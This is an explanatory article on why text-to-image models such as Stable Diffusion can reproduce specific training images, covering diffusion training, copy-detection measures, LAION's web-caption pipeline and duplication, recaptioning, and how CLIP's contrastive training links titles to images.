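# Why a text prompt can reproduce a specific training image: web captions and shared concepts in text-to-image models

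## Text-to-image models and what counts as reproducing a training image

Text-to-image models generate a picture from a written prompt. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) reports that, given the prompt "The Dark Side of the Moon", they typically produce a prism and a rainbow, the motifs on the cover of Pink Floyd's 1973 album of that name. The prompt doesn't mention a prism, a rainbow or the band and, taken literally, describes a lunar landscape.

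The association comes from training, in which the model learns from hundreds of millions of images paired with captions, mostly gathered from the web. It learns what usually goes with terms such as "moon", "oil painting" or "cat", and it can combine these things in new pictures. It can also learn to associate a phrase with one particular picture. Researchers disagree about when an image generated from such a phrase counts as a copy.

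### From prompt to finished image

Most research on copying has used Stable Diffusion, because its developers released the model openly and trained it on a public collection of web images and captions called LAION. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to make images by learning to remove noise. During training, the software takes an image *x*, draws random noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes the two:

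noised image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number *a* sets the mixture of image and noise, from only noise at 0 to the clean image at 1. The software picks a new value of *a* each time it adds noise to an image. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noised image, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise, *ε*. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added.

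Subtracting the noise recovers the image, so the error on a training image is lowest when the prediction leads back to exactly that image. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) observe in *Could It Be Generated?* that diffusion models are in this sense trained to replicate their training images pixel by pixel. Normally they have too few parameters to do so. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million parameters and was trained on more than two billion images, which is less than one parameter for every two images. The network can mostly store only what many images have in common.

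To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. When a user types "The Dark Side of the Moon" into Stable Diffusion, the software splits the phrase into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A text encoder then adjusts these embeddings so that each reflects the words around it. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings.

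A random number generator, started from a number called the seed, fills a grid with noise. The denoiser takes this grid and the prompt's embeddings and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The software removes some of that noise, and the denoiser makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner grid. Stable Diffusion's full schedule has 1,000 such steps, though faster methods use about 50. The denoiser uses the embeddings at every step, usually with their influence amplified. These steps operate on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

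With the common fast methods, randomness enters only at the start, so the same prompt and seed always give the same picture. A new seed should give a picture with a different composition, angle and details. When many seeds give the same picture, the model is not working as it should, and one way of detecting copies is to look for this repetition.

### Four kinds of output

The clearest case of reproducing a training image is a near-copy of the whole image. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist. The model produced a near-copy of a portrait in its training data captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) describes the output as grainier and slightly shifted, but immediately recognizable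 as the same photograph.

A model can also copy part of a training image and invent the rest. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, added the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to descriptions of various pictures. In about a fifth of the results, Stable Diffusion drew a particular sofa from one of its training images, while the artwork on the wall changed with the prompt. They count this as replication because their definition requires only that one object, in the foreground or background, appear identically in a training image, apart from minor changes like those caused by flipping or recolouring. They based the definition on objects because they expected intellectual property disputes to concern objects.

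Copied templates are harder to spot. Online shops publish the same photograph of a room repeatedly, changing only the colour of the carpet, and Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that Stable Diffusion reproduces the room and varies the carpet. The output may not completely match any single training image. It also need not resemble the image whose caption was the prompt, since many captions in such a series can lead to many versions of the room. To confirm the copy, Webster had to search the training data for the most similar image and mask out the region that varies.

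Other generated images are new and share only a subject or a style with the training data. Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable Obama, but Nasr and colleagues found no training image close to it. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, a scene for which the model had no photograph to copy. A model can also reproduce style alone. When Somepalli and colleagues asked for paintings by title and artist, some results reproduced the known painting and others had little more than the artist's style.

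An image containing the prism and rainbow from the cover of *The Dark Side of the Moon* may or may not count as a reproduction of it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic call a close replica of the cover "regurgitation", a recognizable prism in a new composition "transformation", and an actual lunar scene that doesn't evoke the album "independence". The same prompt can produce all three.

How much of this range counts as copying depends on the definition chosen. Ma and colleagues accept only outputs that look "exactly alike" to a training image, excluding even those with a changed viewpoint or rearranged parts. They do so because courts have yet to settle the status of looser derivatives, and because training aims at exact images, so the model's own error can serve as evidence of exact copying. Somepalli and colleagues leave more to the reader's judgment, since the similarity that counts as replication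 depends on the observer and on how much such images vary to begin with (one banana looks much like another). A strict definition gives a count that is hard to dispute but excludes cases like the sofa, while a loose definition includes them along with some images that are alike only because their subject varies little.

### How researchers measure copying

The most literal measure is pixel distance. Nasr and colleagues subtract each colour value in one image from the corresponding value in the other, square the differences, average them and take the square root. On a scale from 0 to 1, they count a distance of 0.15 or less as a near-copy. The Lotz portrait had a distance of 0.031. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The training images closest to the generated image of Obama were all more than 0.3 away from it.

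Pixel distance can flag images that are not copies and miss images that are. Two unrelated pictures on grey backgrounds can agree in most of their pixels, so when comparing generated images with each other, Nasr and colleagues divided each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair. In a separate experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs, even a distance limit of 0.05 returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky that was not a copy was 0.06 from its nearest training image, closer than a true copy that was 0.07 from its source. The true copy could be identified because almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away from it. Webster shows obvious copies that fail the pixel test because the model cropped or slightly distorted the original.

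The usual remedy is the SSCD score, which Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues at Meta introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They wanted online platforms to recognize when someone uploaded an altered copy of an image that moderators had already dealt with. Their network turns an image into a vector, usually of 512 numbers. It trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image, cropped, flipped, blurred, recoloured or overlaid with text and emoji, and learns to give both versions similar vectors. Another term in the training objective pushes the vectors of different images apart. The score for two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is near 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so two tourists' photographs of one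 tower do not qualify.

This makes SSCD much better suited to the job than CLIP, whose embeddings mostly reflect what an image shows. Somepalli and colleagues tested both on pictures they made by cutting an object or background out of one image, altering it and pasting it into another. On a scale where 100 means every true source ranks ahead of every false one, SSCD scored 67 and CLIP scored 20.

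Many studies treat an SSCD score above 0.5 as likely copying. The threshold comes from Somepalli and colleagues, who inspected Stable Diffusion outputs that scored above 0.5 against some training image and saw a significant amount of copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, describes such outputs as likely partial copies, at the level of objects. The documentation of the released code, *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection (SSCD)*, reports that for one version of the network, 90% of the pairs that score above 0.75 on the developers' benchmark are real copies. That benchmark consists of edited photographs, so the 90% figure may not apply to generated images, but 0.5 is clearly a loose cut-off. A score of 0.52 is a reason to look at the pair. Somepalli and colleagues found that some high scores came only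 from the simple texture of the generated image.

SSCD's main weakness is detecting smaller copied parts of an image. In the same tests by Somepalli and colleagues, it scored 99.9 on images that shared a half with their source, but 67 on the pasted objects and backgrounds. *Results and Findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, which analyses a competition among copy detectors, also lists severe crops and overlays onto unrelated images among the hardest cases.

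Suppose an output combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, unrelated one. A whole-image measure cannot place the output very close to both photographs without also placing them close to each other. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing images piece by piece and keeping the best match. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also compare patches. They built test images by replacing a quarter or a half of the picture with copied material. Their method estimated the copied share at 27% and 51%, respectively, while SSCD scores varied widely at these intermediate levels.

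Any measure that compares outputs with training images also depends on which training images the researchers search. Stable Diffusion can produce Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in its training data. But the painting was not among the 12 million images that Somepalli and colleagues were able to search in 2022, so their search could not have detected this reproduction.

Checking whether different seeds produce the same image avoids that problem, because it needs no training images. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images for each prompt, each from a different seed, and flagged the prompt if at least 10 of the images were nearly identical to one another. When they ranked the flagged images by how closely they matched, they could identify 50 memorized images with no false positives. Webster found a variant that needs less computation. Prompts that lead to copies often produce a recognizable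 picture after one denoising step, while other prompts produce a blur, so it is enough to run one step from four seeds and check whether the same edges appear each time.

Agreement between outputs does not show whether the model has copied an image, or which one, and Webster's variant wrongly flagged textures and plain backgrounds. The test of Nasr and colleagues also misses an image that appears in only five of 500 attempts, and it can miss the sofa because the rest of the picture changes. Agreement sometimes flags images that pixel distance misses. In Webster's study, one Midjourney output narrowly failed the pixel test, though Midjourney produced almost the same picture every time.

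Most studies ultimately rely on people to judge copying. Nasr and colleagues looked through their 1,000 most suspicious images and found 13 near-copies that their numerical rule had rejected. But people can only judge the pairs that a program has already selected, and they do not always agree. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic took 1,000 pairs and asked three raters per pair whether the generated image evoked the famous original. Agreement was only moderate (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Partial copies are hard for both people and software to assess. When the raters estimated how much of the original each output reused, their estimates tracked the patch measure closely where reuse was high (a correlation of 0.84) but only loosely in the middle range (0.35).

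### Memorization and reproduction

All these measures apply to outputs. A reproduction is an output that nearly copies a training image, or a distinctive part of one. It is an event that occurs when the model runs with a particular prompt and seed. Memorization is the property of the trained model that makes this event possible. Cooper and Grimmelmann call the event regurgitation and place it at the "front end" of a system. They place memorization at the "back end", where training has fixed the parameters before a user enters a prompt.

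The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" doesn't specify lighting, framing or focus, so many different portraits would fit it. The model returned one that already existed. The argument is that the details missing from the prompt must have come from the model's parameters, because there is no other source.

The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked this way of thinking. He argued that if you measure a toothpick in the right way and translate the result into English, you can find today's *New York Times* in it, so by the same reasoning the newspaper could sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions for measuring the toothpick contain the whole article. A short prompt that produces a long article or a detailed photograph does not contain the whole work. The toothpick also differs from a model that can be made to reproduce some works but not others.

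I think the reply succeeds for short prompts, but the toothpick has a real counterpart in diffusion models.

Ma and colleagues point out that a diffusion model will output any image, including one it has not memorized, if the input is sufficiently tailored. So they set three conditions for memorization: the output matches the training image exactly, some prompt leads to it, and it appears with significant probability under that prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann require only that someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy from the model by any means. The two definitions give the same result for the Lotz portrait but can differ for an image that appears for one seed in a million.

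Under either definition, a model can store an image that most prompts never reproduce. Ma and colleagues took 78 images that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorized, each with a prompt that triggers it, and had another model write a new description of each image. They ran all 156 prompts with 50 seeds each, and 3,645 of the 7,800 outputs were reproductions. Many of the outputs from the new descriptions were not copies. Somepalli and colleagues compare a highly specific caption to a key, one of the few phrases that can retrieve an image from the model's memory.

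The operator of a system can also keep users from seeing a memorized image by refusing certain prompts or screening the outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results but keeps complete scans in its database.

One clear reproduction shows that a model has memorized an image, but researchers can't rule out memorization just because many prompts fail to reproduce the image. They can rule it out when they know that the image was never in the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized an image it was trained on.

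## How web pages supply images with captions

The caption of the Ann Graham Lotz portrait contains her name but doesn't describe how the picture looks. Captions like this are common in training data because people usually write them for search engines, shoppers or blind readers, not for image generators.

Stable Diffusion's developers took their image-caption pairs from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in it. Much of what is known about web captions still comes from this collection, because LAION published its method and data.

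### From web crawl to training set

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. Each of the archive's recent snapshots covers about three billion pages. The team's software searched the code of these pages for image tags, which place pictures on a page, and kept the tags that had alt text. Screen readers can read this text aloud to blind visitors, and search engines can use it to index the picture. The software paired the image address in each tag with its alt text and did not use the visible text around the picture.

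The software then detected the language of each text, downloaded the images, and dropped texts of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. About 50 billion pairs were left for the main filter, which used CLIP. For each pair, CLIP turned the image into an embedding *u* and the alt text into an embedding *v*, and the software computed their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

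English pairs stayed in the collection if they scored at least 0.28, and pairs in other languages stayed if they scored at least 0.26. About 90% of the pairs scored too low.

Small changes to these cut-offs would have greatly changed how many pairs were kept. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp counted 937 million pairs, 16% of the collection, that scored within 0.01 of the minimum. The choice of cut-off was also partly subjective. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, which describes an earlier collection of 400 million pairs, Schuhmann (2021) chose 0.3 after checking by eye how well texts fitted their images, though 0.28 and 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases.

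LAION split the result by language into 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify. The last group includes many product and place names, since a name alone is little evidence of a language. The software also mislabelled many captions. Buschek and Thorp found 34 million labelled as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, and most of those they looked at were in English or some other language.

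Stable Diffusion trained first on the English pairs, known as LAION-2B, and later on a subset that LAION had selected for visual appeal. Schuhmann (2022) explains in *LAION-AESTHETICS* that small models predicted how people would rate each image from 1 to 10. The first model learned from only 5,000 rated images, all AI-generated. According to Buschek and Thorp, a later version also learned from logos and from photographs that users of a hobby photography site had rated. About 600 million English pairs scored 5 or more.

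*The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) tested this scoring model on about 330,000 images of art. Realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists scored highest. Many famous paintings fit that description, but *The Scream* scored between 5 and 6, which is why it was missing from the 12 million images that Somepalli and colleagues searched.

### What alt text contains

According to Buschek and Thorp, fewer than 40% of the images on the web have alt text, and much of it has a commercial purpose. About 140 million of LAION-5B's image-text pairs come from Shopify, which hosts online shops. Shopkeepers write alt text hoping to rank higher in search results. For example, a picture of sunglasses has the text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Another 155 million pairs come from Pinterest, where users save and share pictures. Pinterest uses alt text for the captions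 on its pages, which gave users a reason to write it. A further 72 million come from a site for sharing slideshows, which seems to fill in the alt text automatically with words from the slides.

For works of art, the alt text is often little more than a label. A small LAION subset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, includes a picture captioned "Gustav Klimt Portrait of Adele Bloch (gold foil)". Klimt's painting shows a dark-haired woman in a gold dress covered with eye-like shapes. The caption gives the artist, a shortened title and a material but doesn't describe the woman, the dress or the pattern, so the name is the only text paired with most of what the picture shows.

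Other captions in the subset reflect how each publisher usually labels its images. The National Portrait Gallery in London lists sitter, artist, date and inventory number. A site selling painted copies repeats the title for search engines, as in "Sewing the Sail painting - Joaquin Sorolla y Bastida Sewing the Sail art painting". A dealer's caption for a Japanese print begins "Offered in the Fuji Arts Clearance - only $24.99!" A few captions do describe the picture, such as one about a slow-moving creek with lily pads and a bridge.

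Some captions are more specific than others. "Vincent van Gogh self portrait" fits dozens of paintings, while the Klimt caption fits one composition, or at most two, since Klimt painted the same sitter again a few years later.

Captions like these are good by LAION's own standard, which was whether the text matched the image. Schuhmann reports that the team checked 3,456 pairs from the 400-million collection and counted only three bad captions. A title matches its painting, but it doesn't help a model learn which part of the picture is the dress.

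### Why famous works recur

The best survey of where the pictures came from, published in 2022 by the writer and programmer Andy Baio, covers the 12 million with the highest aesthetic scores. Baio used a search engine that Willison built for their captions and describes in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. The sample is about 2% of the 600 million images in the aesthetic subset and 0.5% of the English image-caption pairs.

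Nearly half of the images came from just 100 web domains:

| Source | Images in the sample |
|---|---|
| Pinterest | over 1 million (8.5%) |
| WordPress blogs | 819,000 |
| Fine Art America (prints and posters) | 698,000 |
| 123RF (stock images) | 497,000 |
| Redbubble (printed merchandise) | 90,000 |
| Wikimedia | 74,000 |

Sellers of prints therefore supplied far more of these pictures than Wikimedia, which hosts the images for Wikipedia.

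Baio also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists' names. Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, came first with 9,268 images, and only three of the top 25 artists were still alive. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name people often added to prompts, had 15 images. Because the search matched names in captions, the counts can include pictures of mugs or calendars with a painting on them, and they leave out paintings whose captions don't name the artist.

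A famous picture gets into such a collection many times because museums, encyclopedias, teachers and bloggers all publish copies, and anyone may sell prints of a painting that is out of copyright. One shop can add several copies, since a poster, a print and a greeting card of the same painting can each have their own image. Their captions can differ by only a word or two if the shop uses a template, as Fine Art America does in "Woods Print featuring the painting Sumie No.3 Cherry Blossoms by Sumiyo Toribe". Wallpaper sites crop the picture to fit different screens. Even a blog can produce several versions, because WordPress automatically saves an uploaded image in different sizes, each at its own address.

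People also repost pictures on other sites with their captions. Baio found 6,292 images hosted by ArtStation, where professional illustrators show their work, and another 2,740 with "artstation" in the caption on sites such as Pinterest.

LAION's process let most of these copies through. In the 400-million collection, Schuhmann's team treated two pairs as duplicates only if both the image address and the text matched. The same picture therefore counted as new if either its address or its caption was different.

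De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic searched that collection for well-known artworks, albums and films, looking for captions that contained the title and images that resembled the original. They found near-duplicates of the works, along with merchandise and images derived from them.

In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) give the most complete count of duplicates. They compressed the CLIP embeddings of all two billion images so that an ordinary machine could search them in a few days. Compression introduces an error, so an image's embedding is some distance from its own compressed version. Exact copies share the same error, so the software counted two neighbouring images as duplicates if their distances agreed to within 1%. Depending on which embeddings they used, they found between 625 and 682 million duplicates, which they round to 700 million, or about a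 third of the collection.

That figure is an estimate. A check against the uncompressed embeddings confirmed about 91% of the matches, but this check also relied on CLIP, which is a weak copy detector. On the other hand, the method misses some real duplicates. The total also includes all kinds of images, famous or not.

Images are duplicated when they appear on many web pages. Fame is one reason this happens, but some of the most repeated images aren't cultural icons. Webster and colleagues show one image that occurs more than 5,000 times and another that occurs 2,000 times. Their examples include a photograph of Sylvester Stallone with the caption "Rambo 5 und Rocky Spin-Off - Sylvester Stallone gibt Updates", a German headline that had ended up in the English subset. Stable Diffusion produces the photograph from that headline with any seed.

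Copies also tend to appear close together on the web. When Somepalli and colleagues looked for large groups of near-identical images, they took eight million consecutive entries from LAION-2B instead of a random sample, because LAION lists similar domains next to each other.

### Whether famous titles pass the filter more easily

LAION filtered its image-text pairs with CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million such pairs. If CLIP's training pairs included Klimt's portrait with its title, CLIP would probably give the two similar embeddings, and another copy with the same title would easily pass the filter. An unknown painting and its title would not have this advantage. The filter could therefore make famous titles more common in LAION's collection than they are on the web.

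This is an inference from how the filter works. Outsiders can't check which titles were in CLIP's training data because OpenAI has not disclosed it. The effect could be large. If 10% of all pairs pass the filter but pairs with a famous title pass 30% of the time, that title's share of the collection triples.

The best indirect evidence comes from *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), which applied the same kind of filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web and kept the 30% with the highest similarity. Pairs with English captions, the kind CLIP had trained on, passed 48% of the time. The filter often made common things more common. Among images with a single face, those labelled male by face-recognition software outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before the filter and by 64% after it. Images from stock-photo sites and from American and British news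 sites also passed much more often than average.

But more common faces did not always pass more often. Hong and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings to group the faces by race, and about two-thirds fell into the white group, yet the Black and Latino groups passed at higher rates. Fame also isn't the same as frequency, so none of these comparisons answers the question for titles.

Printed text may matter as much as fame. In the pairs with the highest similarity scores, Buschek and Thorp found mostly images containing writing that matched the alt text. Unlike paintings, film posters and many album covers have their titles printed on them, so they could score well even if the film or album was absent from CLIP's training data.

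Plenty of obscure art also passes the filter. The Hugging Face subset includes the caption '"Days to Come" original fine art by Sue Dion', in which the words "fine art" may have been enough to reach the cut-off. A direct test would give famous and unknown paintings captions in the same form and compare how often they pass. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to think the filter somewhat favours famous titles, but the large number of copies on the web is the better-supported explanation for why those titles are so common.

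### Replacing web captions with written descriptions

Developers can also keep the images and replace the captions. OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3, and Betker, Goh and colleagues described the method in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023). They argued that web captions leave out backgrounds and the positions, colours and numbers of objects, and are often wrong. One of their examples is a photograph of an iron on a quilt with the alt text "is he finished...just about!"

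Betker and colleagues' captioner is a language model that predicts a caption word by word from the CLIP embedding of an image. After general training on image-text pairs, it still tended to leave out details. They then trained it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, to produce short captions ("a quilt with an iron on it"). They trained a second model on long captions that covered the surroundings, colours, style and any visible text. They used both models to caption every image in the training set.

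"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions," the paper on DALL-E 3, compares three otherwise identical image generators trained on the same pictures with different captions. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic (machine-written) captions, and one used 95% long synthetic captions. Each model generated 50,000 images, and CLIP scored how well they matched their prompts. The two models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when the prompts were original captions, and much higher when the prompts were long descriptions. Training with 95% synthetic captions also beat training with 80% or 90%, and DALL-E 3 used 95% synthetic and 5% original captions.

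The developers kept some original captions so that the model wouldn't adapt too closely to patterns in the synthetic ones, such as always starting with "a". The software chooses between the original and the synthetic caption each time it draws an image for training. An image that occurs 2,000 times in the data would still be paired with its web captions about 100 times in each pass, unless the developers had removed the copies first.

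In the other 95% of cases, whether the title stays in the caption depends on the captioner. A description of Klimt's portrait might mention a woman in a gold dress without naming her. That would weaken the link between the name and the picture and create a new one between the picture and its description.

The captioner can also get names wrong. Betker and colleagues found that it often invented a genus and species for a botanical drawing, even when the real name was printed on the page. As a result, DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species. They did not report a similar test for artworks, but a title is the same kind of detail, since nobody can work it out from the picture alone.

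Recaptioning may affect posters and album covers differently. Betker and colleagues took care that the captioner included prominent words from the image, so a title printed across a film poster has a good chance of appearing in the new caption. If so, recaptioning would remove painting titles more thoroughly than film titles.

Other projects have recaptioned LAION's images. For LAION-COCO, LAION had a captioning model write several descriptions for each of 600 million images and used CLIP to pick the best one. It also published the original captions, so anyone training on the set can use either. Machine-written captions have their own errors. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) includes a caption for some drawings of New Orleans that repeats "a street sign" dozens of times.

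Newer captioners can put names back in. *TDDN* (2026), which presents a model for understanding visual puzzles, replaced captions from a LAION-COCO subset with new ones by Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts images. One original caption described a man standing next to two astronauts in space, while the new one describes NASA suits on display in a museum. In another, "a phone" became a Samsung phone. A captioner that recognizes a phone's maker may well recognize a Klimt painting. If so, recaptioning could preserve the names of the most famous works, and even add them to copies that had no title on the web, while less famous works lose theirs.

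Outsiders can't easily establish how far this applies to current image generators. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested five models, including Google's Imagen 4 from 2025, but could compare the results with training data only for Stable Diffusion 2.1, because the makeup of the other four training sets was undisclosed. Even for Stable Diffusion 2.1, they had to substitute LAION's collection of 400 million images, because the exact list of images the model trained on isn't public.

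## How a model learns that a phrase and an image belong together

A model can learn to connect the caption "Gustav Klimt Portrait of Adele Bloch (gold foil)" with the painting it names, even though the caption doesn't describe the painting. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, part of this learning happened when OpenAI trained CLIP, before the image generator was trained.

### Training CLIP to match images with texts

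*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) explains that OpenAI first tried to train a model to predict the exact words that accompany an image. The model learned slowly because people put such varied text next to their pictures. Learning was much faster when the model only had to pick which whole text belonged to which image. For this task, even a title that doesn't describe the picture is enough if it helps tell the picture apart from others.

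Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The image encoder turns a random square crop of each image into an embedding, and the text encoder turns each text into one. The software then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in the batch. This gives about a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs.

If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of image *i* and text *j*, the model gives the right text for image *i* this probability:

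p(text i | image i) = exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

The number *τ*, called the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity count. The software also computes the probability of the right image for each text, p(image i | text i), by the same formula with the roles reversed. For a batch of *N* pairs, the loss is the average of the two negative logarithms:

loss = −(1 / 2N) · Σᵢ [log p(text i | image i) + log p(image i | text i)]

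After each batch, the software adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss, which raises the similarities of the real pairs and lowers those of the mismatched pairs. Researchers call this contrastive training because the loss depends only on how each pair compares with the rest of the batch. OpenAI went through the whole collection 32 times.

### Why a distinctive title is easier to link than a common phrase

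The temperature is one of the numbers that CLIP learns. It started at 0.07, and Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. Suppose that it is 0.01 and that an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with two rivals. Dividing by the temperature gives 30, 20 and 10, so the probability of the right caption is

e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁰ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995

If the nearer rival's similarity rises to 0.29, the probability becomes

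e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁹ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.73

A lead of 0.10 makes the match almost certain, while a lead of 0.01 leaves more than one chance in four of a mistake.

Klimt's title can easily score far above the other captions in a batch for its image, since hardly any of them will mention Adele Bloch. A phrase like "sunset over the sea" is similar to many other captions. If ten images in a batch have exactly that caption, the text encoder gives all ten texts the same embedding, and none of them can get a probability above 0.1. Training can only move the phrase's embedding towards what the ten pictures have in common, because tying it to one of the sunsets wouldn't reduce the loss further.

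Similar captions don't always prevent a model from linking a phrase to a specific image. The training signal for a pair grows with the remaining chance of error, so it is thousands of times stronger when the model assigns the correct match a probability of 0.73 than when it assigns 0.99995. If two captions differ in a useful way, as "Van Gogh self portrait" and "Van Gogh self portrait with bandaged ear" do, training will keep pushing them apart, but it can't separate identical captions.

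A famous title also occurs many times, but its copies rarely compete because they rarely share a batch. With 2,000 copies among 400 million pairs, one would appear about every six batches on average. When two copies do share a batch, both pair the title with the same picture.

OpenAI collected pairs in a way that probably favoured famous titles too. It searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. According to Radford and colleagues, the terms included the names of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. OpenAI has not published the list, but it very likely includes the titles of the best-known paintings, albums and films.

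### How many pairs form one concept

Web pages about spiders contain photographs, cartoons, diagrams and book covers. CLIP is trained to place all of these near texts that mention spiders, and it uses the same parameters for every image. A feature that responds to anything connected with spiders reduces the loss on all these image-text pairs, while a feature for one photograph helps with only one pair. Training therefore favours features that different kinds of picture share.

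Goh, Olah and colleagues gave the first well-known evidence of such features in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They examined single neurons in CLIP's image encoder by finding the images that activated each one most and generating images to activate it further. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Other neurons respond to particular art styles.

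CLIP learned to recognize words printed in images, and those words could cause it to misclassify an image. One neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that neuron. CLIP's response to printed text helps explain why images with their alt text printed on them got the highest scores in LAION's filter.

The team found no single neuron for some concepts that CLIP could recognize. For example, CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and the team suspected that a combination of many neurons held this information.

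All these neurons are in the image encoder, so the words they respond to are words that appear in a picture. A prompt goes through the text encoder instead. Later researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study whether the two encoders represent a subject in the same way. These small networks break an embedding down into a few features from a long list. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard sparse autoencoders tend to find features that are active only for images or only for texts, though a modified version finds more features that are active for both.

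In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then matched the features that tended to be active for the same image-text pairs. An image feature and a text feature for baseball were active together fairly consistently (a correlation of 0.67) but pointed in different directions (a cosine similarity of 0.58). The team found such differences in CLIP and three similar models.

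A title, a drawing and a photograph of one subject therefore activate features that correspond but are not strictly the same. This is compatible with the training method, because the loss depends on how much more similar the image is to the right caption than to the other captions. In the worked example, a similarity of 0.30 was enough for near certainty.

### How frequency affects what a model learns

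A model has more chances to learn a concept that appears in more training pairs. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, places and activities from standard tests. In five training collections, including two from LAION, they counted the pairs that contained each concept in both the caption and the image, using an image-tagging model to check the images. They tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

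Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 raises accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Common concepts are also more likely to have training images that resemble the test images, which could have explained the pattern. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar pairs from a collection of 200 million and tested a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was lower, but the relation with frequency remained.

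More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Image generators also had trouble with rare concepts. Stable Diffusion models failed to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument, when prompted for one.

In a later study, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs whose objects had never appeared together in the training data. Given the caption, CLIP found the right photograph about as often as it did for familiar combinations. How often each object appeared in the training data predicted how well CLIP did.

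Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that how well a CLIP model recognizes an object also depends on what else is in the image. For each pair of words, they computed how much more often the two shared a caption in LAION's 400-million collection than chance would predict. They then generated 200,000 images showing the things these pairs name. A CLIP model trained on that collection recognized the main object 14 percentage points less often in the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than in the 5% with the most associated. The gap was 10 points when they pasted a small picture of an unrelated object into real photographs.

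These results are compatible. CLIP can recombine things that it has learned separately, but it recognizes them more reliably in their usual company.

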